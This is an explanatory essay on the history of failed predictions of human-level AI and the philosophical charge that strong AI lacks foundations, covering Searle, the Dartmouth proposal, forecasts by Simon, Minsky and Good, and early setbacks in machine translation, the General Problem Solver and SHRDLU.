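# Failed predictions of human-level AI and the case that the strong AI program lacks foundations

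## What is the strong AI program, and what are the two charges against it?

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. Much of the field works on narrow jobs, such as reading handwriting or planning delivery routes. The strong AI program aims to build a machine with the whole range of human intelligence. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and some of the most prominent told the public to expect success within a decade or a generation. Early critics made two charges. Some pointed out that the predicted dates had passed, while others argued that the project lacked foundations, in which case the dates hardly mattered. People on both sides often treat these charges as one, though they need different evidence.

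### Two senses of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defined "strong" AI by contrast with "weak" AI. On the weak view, a computer is a tool that psychologists can use to state their hypotheses about the mind precisely and test them. On the strong view, a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things, so its program explains how human understanding works. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

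Searle had in mind the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could give that sort of answer too, because his group had given them background information about restaurants. Someone who accepts only weak AI sees such a program as a possibly useful model of how people follow stories, while a believer in strong AI adds that the machine understood the story.

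Outside philosophy, many people now use "strong AI" to mean the engineering goal of human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a newer name for roughly the same thing. This second sense of "strong AI" concerns only performance, not consciousness or understanding.

Suppose a company hires someone it knows only by email and phone. Over five years this employee does the accounts, drafts contracts, learns three new software packages, calms an angry supplier and writes a decent retirement speech. Then the company discovers that the employee was a program, and that the same program does equally good work as a lawyer, a chemist or a teacher. That would be human-level AI, but it would still be an open question whether the program understood the contracts it drafted. Searle begins his best-known argument, the Chinese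 room, by granting that a machine could give answers as good as a native speaker's.

Recent papers still distinguish between intelligent performance and consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that today's language programs produce results that are, in many practical settings, indistinguishable from a competent person's. It denies that this makes them conscious, because it holds that consciousness depends on what a system physically is. It also argues that computation alone can't reach full human intelligence, so it rejects strong AI in both senses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It says that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and that one can doubt that current systems are conscious without ruling out that some future machine might be.

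Conversely, a robot could have a mind and still be far from human-level AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions the possibility of one with about as much consciousness as a dog and no grasp of language.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four researchers proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to work for two months.

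They planned to work from what they called a conjecture, and they offered no proof of it. The conjecture was that learning and all other features of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate them. A machine need not have a mind to simulate a feature of intelligence, so the conjecture is closer to the second sense of strong AI than to Searle's.

The four men wanted to get machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer. The computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, they wrote, but the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines already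 available.

The computer scientist Peter Kassan, in *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), found "hubris, and naïveté" in this document, and joked that the ten-person, two-month project was still going fifty years later with tens of thousands of people on it. The joke depends on the summer being a deadline for the whole undertaking, which the proposers never set. Still, they were bold to expect a significant advance in getting machines to use language in two months.

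Historians and textbooks often date the field from this project. *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987) describes that as only partly right, since ideas about thinking machines were much older. But the proposal did contain the two methods that would compete for the next seventy years. Its section on language suggested that much of human thinking may consist of manipulating words according to rules. Its section on "Neuron Nets" described the problem of arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, and said that this needed more theoretical work.

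### Symbolic AI, neural networks and large language models

In symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI", people write down facts and rules in explicit symbols, and the program combines them to draw conclusions. To tell a cat from a dog, a programmer might enter two rules: if an animal meows and has retractable claws, it is a cat; if it barks, it is a dog. Someone then types in that Felix meows and has retractable claws. The program matches those facts to the first rule and prints "cat", and anyone can read the rules to see why. Neither rule covers a silent animal, so someone has to write another. A person or another program also has to turn the actual animal into typed facts. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the boldest claim for this approach, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that manipulating symbols is both necessary for general intelligence, meaning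 that nothing could be intelligent without doing it, and sufficient, meaning that a machine needs nothing else.

A neural network gets its behavior from examples. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection. For example, a single unit can be trained to distinguish cats from dogs using two inputs, ear pointedness and snout length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. A total above zero means "cat", and anything else means "dog". Both weights start at zero, so a cat with ears 0.9 and snout 0.2 gets a total of 0, and the unit wrongly classifies it as a dog. A simple training rule adds the inputs of a missed cat to the weights, which become 0.9 and 0.2. A dog with ears 0.3 and snout 0.8 then gets a total of 0.43, and the unit wrongly classifies it as a cat. The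 rule subtracts the inputs of a missed dog, so the weights become 0.6 and −0.6. With these weights, the cat scores 0.42 and the dog −0.30, and the unit classifies both correctly. The negative snout weight, which makes a long snout count against "cat", came from the examples and not from a programmer.

Real networks start from rawer data than ear measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes image networks whose first layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The networks learn these features in training, and people may not know what they are. Mark Halpern points out in *No Ghost in the Machine* (2020) that if one pixel in the upper right corner happened to be lit in every cat picture, the program might be responding only to that pixel and not to any feature of the cats.

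Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very large neural networks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how developers make them. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The animal barked, so it must be a", a trained model assigns a high probability to "dog". To write a passage, the system picks a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train the same weights further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human judgments of which answers are better. Finally, they build the model into a product, which may treat some of the model's output as commands, such as a database search, and feed the results back in as new text. Many recent models also produce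 lengthy intermediate reasoning before they answer.

Lin argues that "it only predicts the next word" is therefore true of each step but a poor description of the whole system. Lin is equally wary of the opposite mistake of taking competence at a task as evidence of a humanlike mind, which confuses the two senses of strong AI.

### The historical charge

The first charge is that AI researchers have a record of failed predictions. Leading researchers, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, gave dates for human-level AI that passed without it. When a method stalled, researchers often admitted it and announced that some other method was the way forward. Critics can make this charge without a theory of the mind. They argue by induction that because these researchers have been wrong many times, their next claims should be discounted.

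Kassan wrote in 2006 that fifty years of work had yielded "nothing but promises and failures". He described the field's habit of moving on after failures with a term from the philosophy of science, "degenerating research program". He also compared AI with aviation, which had produced airlines, helicopters, jets and supersonic flight within fifty years of the Wright brothers' 1903 flight. The comparison is a little unfair, since it counts aviation's fifty years from a successful flight and AI's from a research proposal. The title of a later piece by Kassan, in *Ten Years Away*, continues "…and Always Will Be", which summarizes the historical charge.

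### The theoretical charge

The second charge is that the project lacks an intellectual basis, and it comes in two versions that are easy to confuse.

In one version of the charge, AI's foundations are unproved assumptions that may well be false. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT and later at Berkeley, made this case in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus objected to the ideas that brains are like digital computers and that explicit rules can capture understanding. Searle, who also taught at Berkeley, attacked a different assumption, that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, reaches a similar conclusion from his perspective as a programmer. He argues that a computer does no thinking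 of its own and only carries out thinking that people did earlier and stored as algorithms.

The other version of the charge is that the strong AI program has no theory, rather than a wrong one. Kassan's complaint about attempts to model the brain was that "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." Someone could accept this without disputing the Dartmouth conjecture, because a precise description of intelligence may be possible in principle even if nobody has one.

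The critics also address different questions. Searle's argument is about whether a machine has a mind, so nothing a machine does could refute it. Dreyfus and Kassan mostly made claims about what machines would be able to do, so performance is relevant evidence.

### Why either charge could be true without the other

A failed forecast doesn't show that a project is unsound. In 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft predicted commercial fusion power in about twenty years. The prediction failed badly, but few people would conclude that the physics has no basis, since the sun runs on fusion. Similarly, AI's founders could have been wrong by decades because they underestimated the work or computing power required, and still have been right that machines can reach human-level intelligence.

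Success on schedule would not show that the foundations were sound, either. If human-level AI had arrived on the earliest date anyone gave, there would be no historical charge, but Searle's argument would be exactly as strong or weak as it is now. Halpern recognized this in an essay for The New Atlantis, *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (2006). In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, questioners try to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Halpern conceded that machines' failure to pass was an empirical fact that could change tomorrow, but held that passing would not prove that they think.

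The version of the theoretical charge that says AI has no theory at all could also hold even if AI succeeds, because engineers sometimes build things they can't explain. Chatbots now have impressive language abilities, which one might have expected to require a general theory of human language inside the machine. But *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that the work behind them has not substantially deepened our understanding of how human minds process language. If so, AI may still lack a theory of language even though it has produced machines that converse.

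Critics use the failed predictions to support the charge that the program lacks foundations. This is somewhat reasonable, because a project without foundations would probably keep failing. But a sound project would miss its predicted dates in much the same way if its leaders kept underestimating the work.

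## What did the founders of AI predict?

Alan Turing made the earliest of the famous forecasts in 1950, five years before the Dartmouth proposal. According to the passage quoted in American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected computers to do well at the "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in about fifty years. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly. The machine would therefore fool people at least three times in ten, which is well short of perfect imitation, where interrogators could only guess and would be right half the time. Turing also thought that by the end of the century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

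Neither part of Turing's prediction came true on time. A writer for American Heritage judged one of the Turing test contests that Hugh Loebner started in 1991, and could always tell a person from a program after a couple of questions. When the writer asked one program twice how it felt about declawing cats, the second reply was "Guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers." Large language models reached Turing's 70 percent mark in the 2020s, roughly a quarter of a century late. Halpern argued in The New Atlantis in 2006 that educated opinion had moved in the opposite direction from Turing's prediction, because people who spoke of a computer "wanting" something increasingly knew they were speaking figuratively. Many people now say that chatbots think, but they can still expect to be contradicted.

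### Simon's ten-year predictions of 1957

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, includes long extracts.

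Simon's talk was about problems that have no reliable procedure for solving them, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. People handle these with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing, and Simon told the audience that computers had begun to do the same. One program found proofs of mathematical theorems, another learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He then made four predictions for the next ten years, all due by 1967.

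Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a chess expert recalls reading the papers on Newell and Simon's chess program and laughing at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess". The prediction mattered to early researchers because many of them believed that explaining great chess playing would explain the core of human intelligence. When Deep Blue won, most people concluded that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

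Another prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". When this came true depends on how strictly one reads it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with a computer, but they designed the proof and the machine checked the cases. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s, without human help, but few people outside the specialty would call that result important. On the strictest reading, which requires a theorem that mathematicians at large cared about and a machine that did most of the work, the prediction did not come true until the 2020s.

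The third prediction was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon had some grounds for this. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and someone he considered a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. But critics hadn't accepted any such music by 1967, and there is no agreed date after that when the prediction came true. A reasonable candidate is the 1990s, when a program by the composer David Cope wrote pieces in the style of Bach that a concert audience thought were by Bach himself. But an audience isn't a panel of critics, and "considerable" is open to interpretation.

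Simon's last prediction was about psychology. By 1967, he expected, psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs or as "qualitative statements" about what programs are like. He meant this literally. He held that a program that simulates human thought is itself a psychological theory, just as a system of differential equations can be a theory in physics. The extract on Conversable Economist breaks off after "qualitative statements", and almost any theory in psychology would satisfy that shortened version. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote more of the sentence in a chapter on Simon, including the requirement that the statements be about programs. The full prediction never came true. Psychologists adopted the vocabulary of information processing, but most of their theories are still not programs or descriptions of programs.

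Simon also made a larger prediction, without a date. He said that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". About twenty-five years later, a critic in The New York Review of Books called that ambition as absurd as it had been in 1957. Calling it absurd is a stronger charge than calling it late, and the charge is much harder to defend now than it was then.

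### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his most quoted forecast in 1960 and reprinted it in a 1965 book. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this usually leave out the sentences around it. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many early predictions and restored the context in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

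Simon used comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, to predict which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Suppose a machine can prepare a hundred payrolls in the time a clerk takes to prepare one, and can clear two building sites in the time a bulldozer driver takes to clear one. The machine is better at both jobs, but a company with only a few machines should use them all for payroll and leave the bulldozers to people. Simon expected people to keep their greatest relative advantage in work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some problem solving that follows no set routine, and in services where customers want to deal with someone face to face.

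Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. That seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage applies even when machines can do every job better, so the passage is compatible with a literal reading of the forecast. Simon also said that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work but that people would "economically" still have plenty to do. The technological claim was wrong in 1980 by a wide margin. The missing sentences do show that Simon did not predict a world without jobs, and his guess that rough physical work would be relatively hard to automate has held up much better than the date.

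### What Minsky said, and what Life magazine printed

Marvin Minsky's undisputed forecasts are vaguer than Simon's. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." The word "may" makes this a modest claim. Minsky died in 2016 without seeing it happen, but if "our" includes his younger readers, the deadline has not yet passed.

By 1967 Minsky no longer hedged. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. He had given up that confidence well before then. In 1982, according to American Heritage, he called the AI problem one of the hardest that science had ever taken on.

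A far more dramatic quotation appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), from the November 20, 1970 issue of Life magazine. Darrach described a visit to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and reported a conversation with Minsky. Minsky supposedly said that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable a bit wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

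Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence, mostly from two histories of the field by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said that Darrach never saw a demonstration of the robot, because the team was changing computer systems during his visit.

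Some of Darrach's mistakes are easy to check. He misspelled the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that, with the right equipment and instructions, Shakey could travel around the moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices. According to Crevier, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

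None of this proves that Minsky remembered correctly. Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. Minsky also recalled agreeing at the time with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine was four to four hundred years away, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky repeating it is from 1981. And someone who wrote the 1967 passage could have said something rash to a reporter. Still, if the quotation is accurate, Minsky's forecast went from "within a generation" to less than a decade in three years, and the only source is a reporter who got much else wrong. The quotation shouldn't count as one of Minsky's forecasts, and anyone who uses it should mention the denial.

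### How I. J. Good's date kept moving

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, made at least four forecasts of roughly the same event within eleven years, and his predicted date moved later over that time.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture published by IBM, Good (1959) guessed that developing "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between about 1972 and 1989, with 1979 as the central estimate. His guess was conditional on somebody doing it within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. "Really useful" was a high bar, because Good believed that no artificial brain would be much use until it was nearly good enough to design a better one. After that, he expected an "explosion", with machines taking over all the problems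 of science.

Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the year as 1978 and the cost as about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The prediction people still cite is in Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected it within a few decades. Muehlhauser gives the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

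No such machine exists at the end of 2026, so we can give only a minimum for how far off it was.

| Year of forecast | Good's date | Wait Good expected | Actual wait, at least | Overdue since the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 years | 67 years | 37 years |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 years | 64 years | 48 years |
| 1965 | by the end of 2000 | 35 years or less | 61 years | 26 years |
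| 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 years | 56 years | 22 years |

Between Good's first forecast in 1959 and his last in 1970, the middle of his range moved from 1979 to 1994, so the predicted wait grew from 20 years to 24. Good was revising in the right direction, but much too slowly. His ranges were also far too narrow. Even on a loose reading of "really useful artificial brain" that counts the chatbots of 2022, the wait from 1959 was 63 years, more than twice the upper limit he gave that year.

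Good predicted the methods of AI much better than the dates. In his 1965 paper, he suggested that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and be very good with language. These suggestions have held up well, since the most capable systems today are large neural networks trained on text and then by reinforcement. His 1962 account of what to expect if his main forecast failed is also a very good description of the first popular chatbots. He wrote that people might then have to settle for machines that are "fantastically useful for information retrieval", and that translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

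### Cautious voices inside the field

Claude Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, and his reputation in the early 1960s was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's, but he was much less optimistic than they were. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine, but someone would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognizing patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components work together and no single component's job is easy to state. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks in that time. He thought the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and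 taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came up at all.

At the same panel John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and said he was no computer expert, listed things that the programs of the day did badly. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered some bets, including one that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce wasn't persuaded, and asked "How long do we have to wait?" and "Will I live so long?"

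In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a cautious research plan in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He cited an Air Force study group that didn't expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but Licklider put little trust in the date and wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". The group's date was the same as Simon's, so the pessimists of 1960 were sometimes fairly close to the optimists.

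McCarthy is the hardest of the founders to classify. He is famous for a similar line, but the earliest sources Muehlhauser found for it are from 1977. One is a Stanford press release about a company that was touring shopping centers with a robot that supposedly did housework and taught children French. Blakeslee (1977) reported that Carnegie Mellon researchers went to see the robot in a department store and noticed a man in a blue suit who muttered into his hand whenever it talked. Asked how far away a real household robot was, McCarthy said that he tended to hedge with "between five and 500 years", a range that nobody can prove wrong before 2477. But he added, "If you ask me to center it, I would say 40 years." That pointed to 2017, when there was still no robot that could safely run a household.

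McCarthy may have been less patient earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. At a 2006 conference, McCarthy said the Dartmouth summer had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

### How the retellings changed the record

Online lists of failed predictions tend to omit or misstate details. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* entry gives the Life quotation as a forecast for 1978 and leaves out Minsky's denial. The same site's *Herbert A. Simon* entry omits comparative advantage and dates the "any work" forecast to the 1965 reprint, which moves Simon's deadline from 1980 to 1985. American Heritage makes the same dating error.

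The lists also make the views of a few people look like those of a whole profession. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how soon human-level machines would arrive. Some of the researchers who published no estimate may have shared Simon's optimism, and others may have had doubts they saw no reason to publish. Donald Michie's 1972 survey is a rare record of such views, and only about a quarter of the computer scientists who answered it expected adult-level machines within twenty years.

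Even without the disputed and shortened quotations, the charge of overconfidence stands. Simon's chess prediction, Minsky's 1967 passage and Good's first two dates were all published under their own names, and all were wrong by decades. Simon and Minsky also led two of the most important research groups in the field, so their optimism carried more weight than an ordinary researcher's. But Shannon, who was just as prominent, gave a much longer estimate in 1963.

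## What happened when the first methods stalled, from 1957 to the mid-1970s?

When Simon and Minsky made their forecasts, they could point to programs that already worked. A machine had turned Russian sentences into readable English, and a single program could solve both logic problems and puzzles. By the early 1970s, another program could hold a sensible conversation about toy blocks. Researchers stalled when they tried to extend each line of work, largely because the machines lacked the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

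### Machine translation

In July 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver sent about 200 acquaintances a memorandum about translating by computer. Early systems looked up each word in a stored dictionary, then used rules of grammar to choose among the possible translations and put the words in English order. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated such a system to the press. Its dictionary held 250 words, and it translated 49 Russian sentences that its designers had chosen in advance, producing correct English such as "TNT is produced from coal." Funding followed, and Bar-Hillel (1960) reported that in 1958 about 150 people in the United States worked on machine translation, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million.

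Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had been MIT's first full-time researcher on machine translation, had come to think that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases the case on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and is very happy when he finally finds it. The story gives its location in the sentence "The box was in the pen."

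"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader picks the enclosure, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. But no sentence in the story mentions sizes. Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by examining enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows about boxes and pens.

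Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually proposed giving the machine that knowledge too. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", and that even that wouldn't be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People work out such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

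Bar-Hillel also warned against measuring progress by the share of the work already done, a mistake he called the "80% fallacy". A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four has three possible translations, only 81 versions remain. Choosing among them could still take many times the effort of everything before, because those choices depend on knowledge of the world. The 80% fallacy is closely related to the first-step fallacy, which treats an early success as evidence that the same path leads to the goal.

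Bar-Hillel wanted to pair the machines with human editors, who would correct the output, and he complained that researchers were neglecting this practical system while they waited for a perfect one. In 1960 he ruled out high-quality automatic translation for "the foreseeable future", and two years later he went further, saying that its quality would "never" approach a qualified translator's, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). The first forecast held for decades, but the second was wrong, and so was his claim that no "imaginable" program could find the right meaning of "pen", which large language models now do routinely.

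By 1964 the government agencies funding the research wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chair was John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories director who had asked Minsky and McCarthy in 1961 how long he would have to wait. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

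The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system often listed alternative words and left the reader to choose, as in "various/different cosmic aircraft". Another took the Russian name for guinea pigs literally and produced "the maritime piglets". For comparison, the committee also printed the sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read than any of the four translations. In tests on physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension.

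Human editors could repair the output, as Bar-Hillel had proposed, but that removed the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33 to translate the same amount themselves. There was also no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered as looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

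ALPAC still wanted the government to fund research on language and computers, but as science, without expecting better translations soon. For practical use, it preferred modest aids, such as a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in a document. In a German trial, translators without such a glossary took 66 percent longer on average. Funders mostly acted on the negative part of this advice. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and an interest in the field became "almost shameful".

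Some researchers had already reached a similar diagnosis. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the work had come up against "a semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. He expected people to succeed some day and said the next step was to acquire the missing basic knowledge, but that how long this would take was "anybody's guess".

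### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw created the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957, the year Simon made his ten-year predictions. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an action that reduced that kind of difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal, and the program applied the same method to that goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the new goal, which leads to a phone call to a repair shop.

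An online guide, *General Problem Solver*, includes a trace of the program working on a logic problem. The program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. The two halves are in the wrong order, so GPS applies a rule that swaps them and gets "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The second halves now match, but the first halves differ, since one contains "if" and the other "or".
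3. GPS considers a rule that converts "and" into "or". The rule doesn't fit an "if" expression, and making it fit is no easier than the problem GPS already has, so it drops the idea.
4. It tries a rule that rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q". This works.
5. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS swaps them, finds that the result is identical to the goal, and stops.

The method applied to a range of problems. In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell described its use on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, simple calculus and the river crossing of the missionaries and cannibals. Newell and Simon also recorded students thinking aloud as they solved logic problems, and found that the students often proceeded much as the program did.

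But someone had to state each task in a formal notation, list the possible actions, and say which differences each action would reduce. All eleven tasks were small and exactly defined. Larger problems ran into the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. A problem that offers ten choices at each step and takes ten steps to solve has ten billion possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs almost three hours to check them all. If the problem takes twenty steps, the same computer needs about three million years. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only three more steps in the same time.

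The solution is to avoid most of the search. If a rule of thumb eliminates eight of the ten choices at every step, the ten-step problem shrinks from ten billion sequences to 1,024. The table of differences in GPS was meant to do this. However, good rules of thumb usually apply to only one subject. A rule that helps with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle is no use for planning a factory, so the more a program depends on such rules, the less general it is.

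Newell and Simon responded by changing the design. Their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* made heavy use of production systems, large collections of if-then rules that can hold much more knowledge about a particular task. Many other researchers stopped trying to build general systems for the time being. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that during the 1970s the field moved from general problem solvers to "expert programs", in part because building general systems was "very hard".

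### SHRDLU and children's stories

At MIT, Minsky and Seymour Papert encouraged students to work on micro-worlds, artificial settings so small that a program could represent everything in them. The most famous result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis around 1970. Its world was a simulated table with colored blocks, pyramids and a box. According to the IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd*, a user could tell the program to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box, and a simulated arm would do so. If a request was unclear, the program could reply that it didn't know which block the user meant.

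Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, objected to the usual practice of studying grammar, meaning and reasoning separately. His program SHRDLU combined them. The sentence "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a pyramid already on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto a block in the box. SHRDLU checked the table and took the first meaning if it found a blue pyramid on a block. Otherwise it tried the second. Bar-Hillel had found that translation programs lacked this ability to use facts about the world to settle what a sentence means. But SHRDLU's world contained only a few dozen facts, and Winograd had supplied all of them.

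In the early 1970s Eugene Charniak, another MIT doctoral student, worked on getting programs to understand stories for young children, whose sentences are simpler than many that SHRDLU could handle. In one of his examples, Janet plans to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A child knows that "it" is the new kite, although the old one was the last kite Penny mentioned. To work this out, a program needs the facts that presents are supposed to please people, that one kite is usually enough, and that shops take back new goods but not old ones. It also needs a way to determine when these facts don't apply, since a boy with one marble may be delighted to get another.

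Charniak wrote small procedures that ran when a relevant sentence appeared and supplied what a child would know. He needed many of them for a topic as narrow as piggy banks, and each topic led to others. Unlike the facts about a table of blocks, the facts that a story about a birthday might require have no obvious limit. Extending SHRDLU therefore required more than adding words to its dictionary. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he was a freshman in 1974. When Hillis joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, he decided that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

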